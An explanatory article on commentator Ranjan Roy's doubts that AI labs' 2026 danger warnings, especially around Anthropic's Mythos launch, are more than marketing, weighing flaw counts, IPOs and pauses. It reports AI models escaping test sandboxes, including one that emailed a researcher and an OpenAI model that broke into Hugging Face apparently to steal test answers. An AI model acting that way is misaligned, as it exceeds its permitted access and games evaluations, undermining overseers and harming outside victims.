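# Ranjan Roy's doubts about AI catastrophe warnings

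## Who Ranjan Roy is and how his views on AI risk are known

Ranjan Roy is a former currency trader who comments on the technology business and works for a company that sells artificial intelligence. He writes an email newsletter, Margins, with the software engineer Can Duruk. On Fridays he discusses the week's news on Big Technology Podcast with its host, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. In 2026 much of that news was about AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and their warnings about the dangers of those models. Roy doubted many of the warnings, mainly because he thought the companies stood to gain from them.

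Duruk and Roy describe Margins as a newsletter about how technology is changing business, with a slight focus on security and media, and say they don't take themselves too seriously. Their short biography of Roy, which predates his current job, covers his trading, including a stint at Bank of America, and his time as a business manager at the Financial Times. The Org's *Ranjan Roy*, a staff directory entry, lists him as running strategy at the apparel brand Adore Me from 2018 and as a vice president in charge of Writer's retail business from April 2025. *Building with words*, from Writer's own podcast, confirms the job, introducing him as the company's retail industry lead, and says he first saw how generative AI could be useful at Adore Me, where he automated the writing of product descriptions.

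Roy earns his living from the technology whose makers he criticises, since Writer sells businesses a platform for AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The company's *From adoption* describes the platform as combining Writer's own language models with a store of the customer's data, which serves as the agent's memory, and a framework that governs how the agent plans and uses tools.

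### Reading announcements as communications

Roy's best-known piece of writing is about food delivery, not AI. In 2020 he reported in Margins that the delivery company DoorDash was selling a pizzeria's $24 specialty pizzas for $16 while paying the restaurant the full price. As Gizmodo retold it, the owner could in theory keep ordering his own pizzas and make $8 on each. A few months later DoorDash filed to sell shares to the public, and Roy compared the filing's opening pages with its details in *doordash and societal arbitrage*. The filing opened with a touching story of immigrant life and of a platform that would empower small businesses. Further in, Roy found, the company made clear that the partnerships it depended on were with big national chains.

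Roy's essay on the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, *SVB and the Wealth Creation Flywheel*, is a closer parallel to his later remarks on AI. The bank's customers were largely start-ups and their investors, and as it failed, prominent venture capitalists warned of an extinction-level event for start-ups. Roy first explained why this was improbable. Regulators wind up failed banks in an orderly way, he wrote, and depositors get nearly all their money back. The bank's $120 billion portfolio of government and mortgage bonds was so easy to sell that regulators could have disposed of it within hours. He then asked why investors had spread panic. His kindest explanation was that they had worked each other up in private chats, though he gave many of them more credit than that. He thought their sudden concern for ordinary employees was ridiculous. One fund manager who spoke up for start-up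 workers that weekend had praised mass layoffs at Meta just before it, and did so again just after. Roy noted that the episode had left technology investors better off, because markets now expected smaller rises in interest rates, but he admitted that the motive still confused him.

That essay has a weakness that matters for what came later. Roy published it after the government had rescued the depositors, so nobody found out how bad things would have been without a rescue. He also admitted that he had briefly feared chaos himself. When a warning prompts a response, it is hard to judge afterwards whether the warning was right, and the same is true of warnings about AI models that a company then holds back.

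By 2026 Roy had made a running joke of his habit of reading the news this way. In Big Technology Podcast's *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon, Bloodbath at Block, The Citrini Selloff* (2026), recorded on 27 February, Kantrowitz suggested that Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, was turning its quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of AI into good publicity. Roy replied that he had an "affliction" of looking at everything through a "marketing and communications lens" and worried that Kantrowitz had caught it. In StationLM's *Anthropic’s Mythos Dilemma, Violence Against AI, Tokenmaxxing at Meta* (2026), a transcript of the 10 April episode, Roy again admitted to seeing things through "a lens of a comms professional" before laying out a minute-by-minute timeline of an Anthropic product launch.

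Roy is as suspicious of boasts as he is of warnings. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a $110 billion funding round in February, he said it was impossible to tell how large the round was. Up to $50 billion of it was to come from Amazon, and that money might depend on OpenAI selling shares to the public or reaching "artificial general intelligence", a milestone with no agreed definition. He regularly complains about annualised revenue, which a company calculates by multiplying one good month by twelve. When Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, said AI had let him lay off half the staff, Roy took this as cover for slowing growth and overhiring. This consistency counts in his favour, because he did not invent a special standard for people who say AI is dangerous. It also makes his suspicion weaker evidence about any one announcement, since he is similarly suspicious of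 nearly all of them.

### An enthusiast with something to sell

Despite his doubts about catastrophe warnings, Roy expects a lot from the technology. In the February episode he predicted that autonomous office work by agents would be the big trend of 2026, though he conceded that he was "talking my book", a trader's phrase for recommending what you already own. He thought a year of products that did not work had damaged the reputation of the word "agentic", but that working agents had now arrived. Kantrowitz, who had been using Claude's coding tool heavily enough to hit its limits every couple of hours, said he felt the change too but thought Roy was far too trusting. As Kantrowitz described their difference, Roy believed that agents would eventually be good enough to fire weapons, while Kantrowitz wanted a human to take any shot. Roy called that a reasonable characterisation.

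By April he was, if anything, keener. He told Kantrowitz he had been "fired up" since the previous July about his work at Writer on what engineers call a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and data, controls which actions it takes and feeds the results back in. He cited a Stanford study in which, as he described it, changing only the harness produced a sixfold difference in a model's performance on the same test. He also mentioned that he had come third in an internal Writer report on how many tokens each employee used. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and counting them gives a rough measure of how heavily someone uses it. Roy thought constant experimentation was the only way to learn, so he approved of such reports as long as bosses kept them out of performance reviews.

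Roy's enthusiasm for AI means his doubts can't be dismissed as those of someone who hasn't used it or doesn't believe it works. But it also gives him an interest of his own. He has argued on the show for years that the product built around a model matters more than the model, and Writer's business depends on that being at least partly true. In February he listed Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, among the few competitors in Writer's market. In April, after hearing Anthropic's claims for its new model, he wondered, half joking, whether the model would matter at all or whether everything would come down to who had the best harness. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic profits from them should also discount Roy's views somewhat. To his credit, Roy supplied the grounds for this himself, and he promised to say so on air if his view of products and models turned out to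 be wrong.

### What he doubts

Discussion of AI danger mixes several fears that need different evidence. The largest is about existential risk, the risk that something kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's future. People who think AI is likely to cause such a catastrophe are often called doomers, an informal and usually dismissive word. Judging whether AI could cause extinction requires reasoning about systems more capable than today's, what they would pursue and whether people could stop them.

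Whether a particular model is dangerous now is a separate question. Anthropic made such a claim about Mythos, the model it announced on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The evidence for this kind of claim is more ordinary, such as how many software flaws the model finds and how many of them an attacker could use. Assessing the fear that AI will destroy jobs or drag down the whole economy requires figures on hiring, wages and spending. A model could be a formidable hacking tool without threatening human survival, and mass unemployment could happen without either danger. An oversold product launch in 2026 would barely affect the argument that AI could eventually cause human extinction.

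Roy and Kantrowitz do not distinguish between kinds of AI risk, and they have no need to in a casual Friday conversation. When Roy said in February that he was "not too doomer", he was talking about layoffs in the technology industry. When he said in April that a company truly on the "precipice" of destroying humanity ought to "take a breather", he was discussing an announcement about cyberattacks. The newspaper report that Kantrowitz had read out described widespread online disruption, which is bad but far short of the end of humanity. Because Roy responded to a claim about hacking by talking about extinction, a listener could think that he had rebutted the case for extinction, or that Anthropic had just made it. Roy does not argue in either episode that AI could not kill everyone. He also does not put a probability on that outcome or discuss the technical reasons people give for fearing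 it.

Roy mostly questions the people who issue the warnings, rather than what they say. In April he took the same approach to financial advice, saying he had never understood people who sell investment tips, because if the tips were so good the sellers would simply use them. He was arguing from conduct, inferring from what people do that they don't believe what they say. An argument from motive is based instead on what they stand to gain. Both are sensible reasons to give someone's claims less weight, especially when nobody outside the company can check them, but neither can show that the claims are false.

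Roy knows this, at least when pressed. The publicity for Mythos included a story that the model had sent a researcher an unexpected email, and Kantrowitz asked whether he and Roy had grown so used to doubting that they could no longer recognise a real advance. "I do recognize this could have happened," Roy replied. He was bothered that he had to struggle to believe it, given how carefully the company had staged the story. His complaint was about trust, and he openly left the facts unsettled. In the bank essay he had tested the warning against banking history before turning to motive, but he does less of this on AI. He cited one press report that questioned how many of Mythos's discoveries anyone had verified, but he mostly talked about timing, incentives and the coming share sales.

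### The record

There is no known Margins essay by Roy on AI catastrophe. The directory page Reletter's *Margins by Ranjan Roy and Can Duruk* counts 182 issues, and the newest it lists is about Silicon Valley Bank. The three before it are a piece by Duruk on fads, one by Roy on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and one by Duruk on Google and ChatGPT. Roy's views on AI danger are therefore known mainly from his spoken remarks, which are loose. He interrupts himself, tries out a word and withdraws it. In February he joked that the United States had not yet invaded Iran because the military had hit its usage limit on Claude, then took the joke back. It would be unfair to him to hold such remarks to the standard of a written argument, or to build a theory out of them that he never offered.

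Machine transcription also introduces errors. The February transcript spells Writer as "rytr", and its speaker labels cover the advertisements as well as the two hosts, so an ad for a recruitment website carries the label otherwise used for Roy. StationLM's April transcript has no speaker labels. It calls Roy "Ron John Roy", sometimes spells Anthropic as "Anthropoc", and turns his phrase for two labs racing to sell shares, "death race", into "death rate" a little later. Readers have to work out who is talking from context, the names the hosts call each other, and details such as a mention of working at "Ryder". The site's summary of the episode also contains the phrase "AI safety theater", which sounds like something Roy might say, but neither host says it in the conversation.

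The most likely mistake is to attribute Kantrowitz's opinions to Roy. Kantrowitz gives his own views as well as asking Roy questions. He was the first to set out the interpretation of Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon as marketing, though he also credited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with real values. In April he concluded that Mythos was neither earth-shattering nor a "nothing burger". His newsletter, also called Big Technology, published *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, which says that doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith but that others with different intentions are exploiting them. Roy, by contrast, criticizes companies that warn about their own products. In the two episodes, he does not discuss whether independent researchers who fear extinction are sincere, or whether anyone is exploiting them.

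The two also returned to these subjects in other episodes. Show notes on the podcast site VoiceRank describe a Friday discussion with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, that covered a departing Anthropic researcher's warning that "the world is in peril". The notes for a later episode list whether Anthropic really believes in the power of Mythos as a topic. Because the notes don't show which host said what, the February and April conversations are better evidence of Roy's views.

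## Are the warnings marketing?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and Project Glasswing, which would let about 50 organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. Members included Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. On the podcast three days later, Roy argued that the launch was marketing, and he had drawn up a timeline to support this.

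Roy's timeline, as given in StationLM's transcript, begins with Anthropic publishing the announcement at 2:06 pm. At 2:15 it released the system card, the document in which a lab reports a new model's abilities, tests and risks. A footnote in the card, which was about 250 pages long, mentioned that a copy of the model, Mythos, had got out of its test environment and emailed a researcher. At 2:32 that researcher, Sam Bowman, posted a thread of about twenty tweets. One said that the email had reached him while he was eating a sandwich in a park, and that the copy that sent it should have had no internet access. Within the hour many publications had covered the story, all of them mentioning the sandwich, and friends repeated the detail to Roy. He reasoned that nobody writes a thread that long in 17 minutes, so Anthropic must have prepared it, briefed journalists in advance and chosen the sandwich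 detail to spread the story.

His other premises were about incentives. Outsiders couldn't try the model and had to take Anthropic's word for it. The partner companies all had "a massive interest in AI succeeding". Anthropic had raised money about two months earlier at a valuation of $380 billion, and someone had told Roy that it was in a "death race" with OpenAI to go public, in which whoever came second would be in a terrible position. Still, Roy called the rollout "genius" and said that Anthropic, after a year of impressive models, was as likely as anyone to have made a leap. But he had trouble accepting that Mythos was as important or as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, because the company had so much incentive to exaggerate.

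### What the timing proves

Kantrowitz agreed that the launch was self-promotional but objected that a real breakthrough would look the same, since a lab that had made one would also announce it, coordinate the publicity and have some crazy story to tell.

Suppose a listener believed before 7 April that there was a one in three chance that Anthropic had a model far better at hacking than any earlier one. If Anthropic would have staged the same launch with or without such a model, the launch is not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at one in three. The race to sell shares is a reason to trust Anthropic's word less than a disinterested person's, but ignoring Anthropic's word only returns her to her original estimate. To conclude that Mythos was oversold, Roy needed evidence about Mythos.

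Roy had a stronger case about the sandwich anecdote. It was one story in 250 pages, but it became the part everybody remembered. Even if it is entirely true, a reader who knows only that story has a lopsided idea of what Anthropic found. It also doesn't help anyone who has software to patch. Kantrowitz offered a more innocent explanation, that the story caught on because people understand an email and a sandwich but not a 99 per cent score on a benchmark.

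Kantrowitz also asked whether Roy would have preferred Anthropic to work in secret, if it was telling the truth. Roy thought it could have held its meetings and been careful without telling the world. Secrecy would have been hard with 50 partners and with flaws to report to software projects everywhere, but Anthropic could have done that work without telling the sandwich story.

### Thousands of flaws and 198 reviews

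Roy's evidence about the model came from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*. Anthropic had spoken of thousands of severe flaws. The article objected that this claim rested on 198 manual reviews, and that many of the flaws were in old software or were impossible to exploit. Roy relayed these objections from memory. Kantrowitz then read long passages of the article aloud and said it pointed towards hype.

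Anthropic's technical account supports the main objection. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they have identified thousands more high-severity and critical flaws, but a paragraph later they write that they can't be certain of the severity. Contractors paid by Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. The researchers projected the rest from these results.

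Projecting from a sample is legitimate. If the 198 reports were a random sample, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 84 and 93 per cent. But they probably weren't random, because Anthropic normally sent the contractors the flaws that looked worst. Anthropic had a reasonable basis for its estimate of "thousands", but phrased it as a count.

Tom's Hardware was less reliable than its source on the details. It said Mythos could not exploit any of the flaws it found in the core of the Linux operating system, but Carlini and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on Linux that let someone with limited access to a machine gain much more. The article also said the model was tested on 7,000 software projects, when the number was roughly 1,000. It left out the comparison that most weakens its case, in which the models started from flaws in the Firefox browser that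 Mozilla had since repaired. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced one 181 times.

Those figures are Anthropic's too, and Roy was entitled to discount them. Nobody outside could check most of the findings in April, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admit that this makes some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. The company promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had that exact text in April, but this doesn't prove that the finding matters.

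Other critics challenged the evidence more directly than Roy did. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes an experiment in which the security researcher Stanislav Fort found that eight cheap, freely downloadable models could all find one of Anthropic's showcase flaws. This objection doesn't depend on Anthropic having a commercial motive. It is limited, though, because Fort knew in advance which flaw he was looking for, and because turning a flaw into a working attack is a further step, where Anthropic reported the biggest improvement.

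### Would the partners lie?

Kantrowitz, borrowing an objection from a user on X, also asked whether Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the other partners were all teaming up to lie about a run-of-the-mill model. Roy said he wasn't alleging a mass conspiracy. He thought companies that all want AI to look transformative could go along with an exciting launch without conspiring. Some of the partners do have that interest. Nvidia sells the chips, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hackers. Roy's answer was fair on 10 April, because the partners had publicly only agreed to try the model.

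By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Companies are usually reluctant to disclose hundreds of flaws in their own products, so these reports are stronger evidence of Mythos's abilities than a company's logo on a launch page.

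The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, also tested Mythos. It was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks from start to finish. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, discusses the institute's evaluation in *Claude Mythos, evaluated*. He concluded that the model was nowhere near as scary as some commentators had claimed, but that it did help attackers more than its predecessors had. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was getting "similar results to Anthropic". Altman was not a neutral source, but he had no reason to flatter a rival.

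Roy was right that he and nearly everyone else had to speculate, but some outsiders could test the model, and they found a real advance. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a version for general use with unprecedented limits on what users can do.

Anthropic's May update also contains a figure that supports Roy's doubts. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had by then assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent deserved the rating. In April, contractors had appeared to agree with the model much more often. Anthropic had overstated the severity of the flaws, but the reviewers still confirmed 1,094 serious ones in open-source software alone.

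### The pile of unfixed flaws

The complaint about 198 reviews was out of date by the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which its people had reviewed about 6,000. The complaint was now that hardly any flaws were getting fixed.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck made from Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November.

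| Entries in Anthropic's figures, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Garrity wrote in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the lack of evidence at Glasswing's launch had made him wonder whether it was an overhyped marketing campaign. Roy had the same suspicion. Only 15 of the fixes had come since early September. Garrity could trace 442 flaws in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them. He also cited Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. Stenberg had rejected 19 of Anthropic's 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor,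 with nine still to assess.

The curl result is awkward for Anthropic because it concerns the quality of the findings. The low number of fixes doesn't show that the findings are poor, since an unrepaired flaw is still a flaw, and thousands of unrepaired flaws would make a capable hacking model more dangerous. The backlog does undermine Anthropic's promise that Glasswing would make software safer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own dashboard and thought only part of it was justified. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch.

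The fact that attackers have used only two of the flaws doesn't mean much either. Anthropic withheld the model to keep it from attackers, so the low number of attacks could mean that the danger was small or that the precaution worked. Roy's essay on Silicon Valley Bank had the same problem. Garrity accepts that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Roy conceded in April, with some effort, that the sandwich email could have been real. A much worse incident happened at OpenAI in July, which Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI was running a hacking test on an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Instead of solving the test, the model broke out of its isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people, apparently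 to steal the answers.

This incident makes the sandwich email much easier to believe but doesn't confirm it, because the email involved another company's model. The incident is also hard to describe as a publicity stunt, since it had a victim outside OpenAI and made the company look careless.

Roy has made no known comment on the break-in. Big Technology Podcast covered it in an episode, but Kantrowitz's guest was Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's chief security officer. It is unclear whether Roy now finds such stories easier to accept.

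### Who else gives warnings, and who doesn't

The argument from motive doesn't explain all AI warnings, because some came from people who had nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned since then that AI could escape human control. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gives similar warnings and doesn't work for an AI company. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These warnings aren't evidence about Mythos, because they concern human survival rather than software flaws.

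Most heads of the largest technology companies play down fears about AI, which would also be surprising if fear sold the technology. When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has gained as much from the boom as anyone, calls talk of existential threats ridiculous.

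The marketing theory could still hold if it were limited to Anthropic and perhaps one or two other companies. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, and Huang has accused it of wanting to look like the only company that could develop AI responsibly. Nvidia sells chips to every lab, so it gains nothing from the idea that only some labs are fit to build AI. Reassurances about AI can also be as self-interested as warnings. Huang wants to keep selling chips, and Roy works for a company that gains when businesses trust AI agents.

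### "A pretty good villain"

Later in the April episode, while discussing the coming midterm elections, Roy said the industry had put forward unlikeable people who told the public that half of all jobs would go and that the technology was extremely dangerous, while it made a few people "ungodly rich". "So I think it's a pretty good villain," he said. But if the warnings turn AI into a villain, they seem a strange way to promote it.

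Newport took up that puzzle in May in a podcast episode, *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (2026). He imagined the head of Pfizer announcing a promising psoriasis pill that would probably turn much of the population into zombies. The usual explanation is that warnings of doom attract investors, because a company able to automate every job must be worth a fortune. Newport thought this was only "partly true". He traced the rest to a West Coast subculture that had worried about unlikely catastrophes since long before ChatGPT, reasoning that even a small chance of an enormous loss is a large expected loss. The labs' leaders came from that subculture, and Newport thought they simply "kept talking the way that every single person they knew was talking".

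Roy thought the race to hold IPOs was producing the danger talk, but Newport thought the IPOs were ending it, because East Coast bankers were asking the labs why they kept terrifying their customers. Newport admitted this was speculation, though he could point to a recent statement from Altman that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term. By June he was angrier, and in *Dear AI Companies* he called the labs' style of publicity "doom trolling" and asked them to explain the benefits of their products like normal companies.

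Some investors agree that the warnings are bad for business. In August Gavin Baker, a technology investor, complained on the All-In podcast that Dario Amodei was turning the public against AI. Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei wrote on X that he didn't think warnings were the main cause of the public's hostility, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He said a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not repair it. He wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

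People sometimes accuse Amodei of warning too much because it helps Anthropic, but Baker's complaint was that the warnings hurt everyone. Amodei's reply to Baker therefore doesn't answer Roy, who would probably agree with Amodei about the trust. It comes closer to answering David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and a host of All-In, who alleged that Anthropic uses fear to obtain regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Roy leaves this motive out of his account of the Mythos launch. Amodei said the company tries to propose rules that burden the leading labs and exempt smaller ones.

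Roy's two observations can both be true if investors and the public listen for different things. When a company says its model is too dangerous to release, an investor may hear mainly a boast about the model, while someone worried about her job hears a threat. The company then benefits from its warning, but the public resents the whole industry, including firms that never warned anyone. That would explain why Baker was so annoyed.

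The events of 2026 are consistent with this but don't prove it. A Quinnipiac poll in March found that most Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, the reverse of a year earlier. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, and Newport credits much of the rise to the launch of Mythos between those dates. But sales were also growing fast. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Roy distrusts annualised revenue, but growth on that scale would have drawn investors to Anthropic even if nobody had found its models frightening.

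## If AI is so dangerous, why do the companies not stop?

When Kantrowitz asked in April how Anthropic should have launched a model that really was dangerous, Roy rejected the idea of a launch. "Then don't IPO, don't raise more money," he said, according to StationLM's transcript. He said a company on the edge of destroying humanity should stop and "take a breather".

The argument from conduct assumes that people who believed their product might destroy humanity would stop building it, or at least stop raising money to build it faster. The labs are instead speeding up and racing to sell shares. Roy leaves his listeners to conclude that the labs don't fully believe their own warnings, or that the danger is smaller than the labs say.

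The first of those conclusions is about the labs' sincerity, but the second is about the danger itself and requires assuming that the labs privately know how dangerous their models are and that their behaviour reveals it. That is plausible for a new model that only its maker has tested, but much less so for the risk of extinction, which nobody can measure. A doctor who smokes may not believe his own advice, but cigarettes are still bad for his patients. Roy has made no known direct statement on whether AI could cause human extinction, even in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement comparing that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

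### What counts as a breather

Roy himself mentioned that some people had argued that holding Mythos back was already a breather, but he didn't answer this objection and went on to talk about the race to go public. Kantrowitz thought a restricted release would be responsible if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. He seems right about the danger of hacking, because a head start lets defenders repair software, which cancelling a share sale wouldn't do.

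Still, a company can have other reasons to hold a model back. Kantrowitz suggested one that he admitted was a bit "tinfoil hat". Claude and ChatGPT began as demonstrations of models that the labs wanted to sell to other businesses. By 2026 both labs were building their own products that could operate a person's computer, and they might prefer to keep their best models for those. Roy rather liked this theory, but asked why Anthropic would then give Mythos to Google and the other partners. Kantrowitz replied that Microsoft, for instance, was getting the model to test and not to sell, and Roy accepted that. The theory implies that Anthropic could have held Mythos back for profit and called it caution, but it became harder to believe in June, when Anthropic put newer versions on general release.

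Roy also joked about OpenAI's next model, code-named Spud. He imagined Altman declaring it the most dangerous thing in human history and then releasing it to American users within 24 hours. He thought Anthropic would have to follow. Roy was mocking Altman, but the joke also contains the labs' main defence, which is that a company can't hold back for long if its rivals won't.

### Leaving the field to others

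In a podcast interview in July 2025, Amodei told Kantrowitz that it made him very angry when people called him a doomer. His father had died of an illness that became largely curable a few years later, so he knew the harm slow progress could do. He said he warned about the risks so that safety research would be done in time and the industry would not have to slow down. He also said that if models became much more powerful and the methods for controlling them did not improve, he would tell everyone to stop building, though he doubted China would listen. The Friday episode of 1 August discussed whether Anthropic's convictions were earnest, but there is no known record of Roy's answer.

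Amodei was denying Roy's first premise. Suppose an executive thinks that the industry has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that her company lowers this to 9 per cent by developing safety methods that its rivals copy. She has good reason to carry on, even though she thinks the danger is enormous. If her company mostly makes its rivals hurry, and so raises the chance to 11 per cent, she should stop. Nobody outside can tell which of these is true, and she has a large financial interest in believing the first. That is a fair reason to distrust her estimate of whether her company reduces the risk, but it doesn't show that she is pretending to be afraid.

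Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, has described the same trap with less confidence in the labs. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he called the race a very risky gamble. He wrote that even a lab that wanted to be careful had to speed up because others could cut corners to catch up. He was a guest on Roy and Kantrowitz's show, Big Technology Podcast, on 13 February 2026, but what Roy said to him is unknown. The notes for the episode, which has "AI Safety Apocalypse" in its title, list among the topics a viral essay on AI progress and what it got wrong about self-improving AI.

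In June 2026 Anthropic published an account of how AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause as it prepared to go public. Anthropic's own wording was more guarded. It wrote that if there were a way to slow the technology effectively, "we think that would likely be a good thing" (quoted by mtslive, 2026, in *6/4*). The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *7 June 2026*, summarised the request as an "option" for the world to slow down, under the heading "Anthropic calls pause again, again".

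Anthropic gives up nothing by favouring a slowdown that everyone would have to join, at least until everyone agrees to it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that OpenAI had published a paper similar to Anthropic's, and that both companies had released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight. This is perhaps the best evidence for Roy's second premise, but companies that sincerely wanted a general slowdown and saw no sign of one might have done the same. Roy and Kantrowitz discussed Anthropic's paper that month. The episode notes include questions about whether it was marketing and whether Anthropic could stay ethical as a public company, but not Roy's answers.

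### "Don't IPO"

Competition may explain why a worried lab keeps building, but Roy had also told Anthropic not to sell shares. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply in October, which presented the IPO itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. This makes sense if one accepts Amodei's reasoning, because a lab has to keep up with the others to influence them, and keeping up is very expensive. Anthropic also had a financial interest in believing this, because it was about to raise a great deal of money.

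Anthropic also told investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies selling shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue over omissions, so company lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The warning is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic is frightened, but Anthropic did give investors a version of what it had been telling the public.

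By 22 November Anthropic had gone public, in what the notes to TWiT's *That's What Xi Said* (2026) call a "record-breaking IPO". Roy's advice was a better guide to the future than to anyone's sincerity. A private company that wants to stop for six months has to persuade a fairly small group of investors, while a listed one has to explain itself as its share price falls every day. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest against profit and could still order a pause, but the IPO has made that harder.

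### Pauses and resignations

OpenAI did once pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI lost time in the share race by pausing, and anyone who thinks that race governs everything the labs do has to explain why it did so. The pause was still a much smaller step than the one Roy asked for. OpenAI resumed training once it had tightened its controls, and a company might pause after such a failure simply to avoid another embarrassment like the break-in at Hugging Face.

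Employees of AI labs also signed a letter in 2026 on pacing the technology's development. Lab employees often own shares in their companies, so a slower pace could cost them money. That makes it harder to dismiss their concern as salesmanship, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting.

Some researchers have also quit. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that the company had put products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left the same year. He was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI, which later dropped the condition. The researcher whose warning came up in the Adler episode was leaving Anthropic.

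These people did roughly what Roy says believers would do, which gives his first premise some support. Their actions are also good evidence that some of the fear inside the labs is real. The beliefs of their colleagues who stayed are harder to judge. Some may be less worried, and others may think, as Amodei does, that they can do more good from inside.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for using Claude on principle, and Roy was not very impressed. On the 27 February episode of Big Technology Podcast, Kantrowitz traced the dispute to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the military used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a data company that works with Anthropic. An Anthropic employee then asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used, and the dispute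 grew from there. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had until that Friday to agree, and Amodei publicly refused on the Thursday.

Kantrowitz thought Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting mostly over hypotheticals. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either use. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not held up the military's adoption of Claude. A defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon had asked at one meeting whether it could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had answered that they could call and work it out. Anthropic said this was false and that it had agreed to missile defence. Kantrowitz saw a clash of cultures. Roy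 agreed, and said it was rare for him to find so little in a story about autonomous weapons killing civilians.

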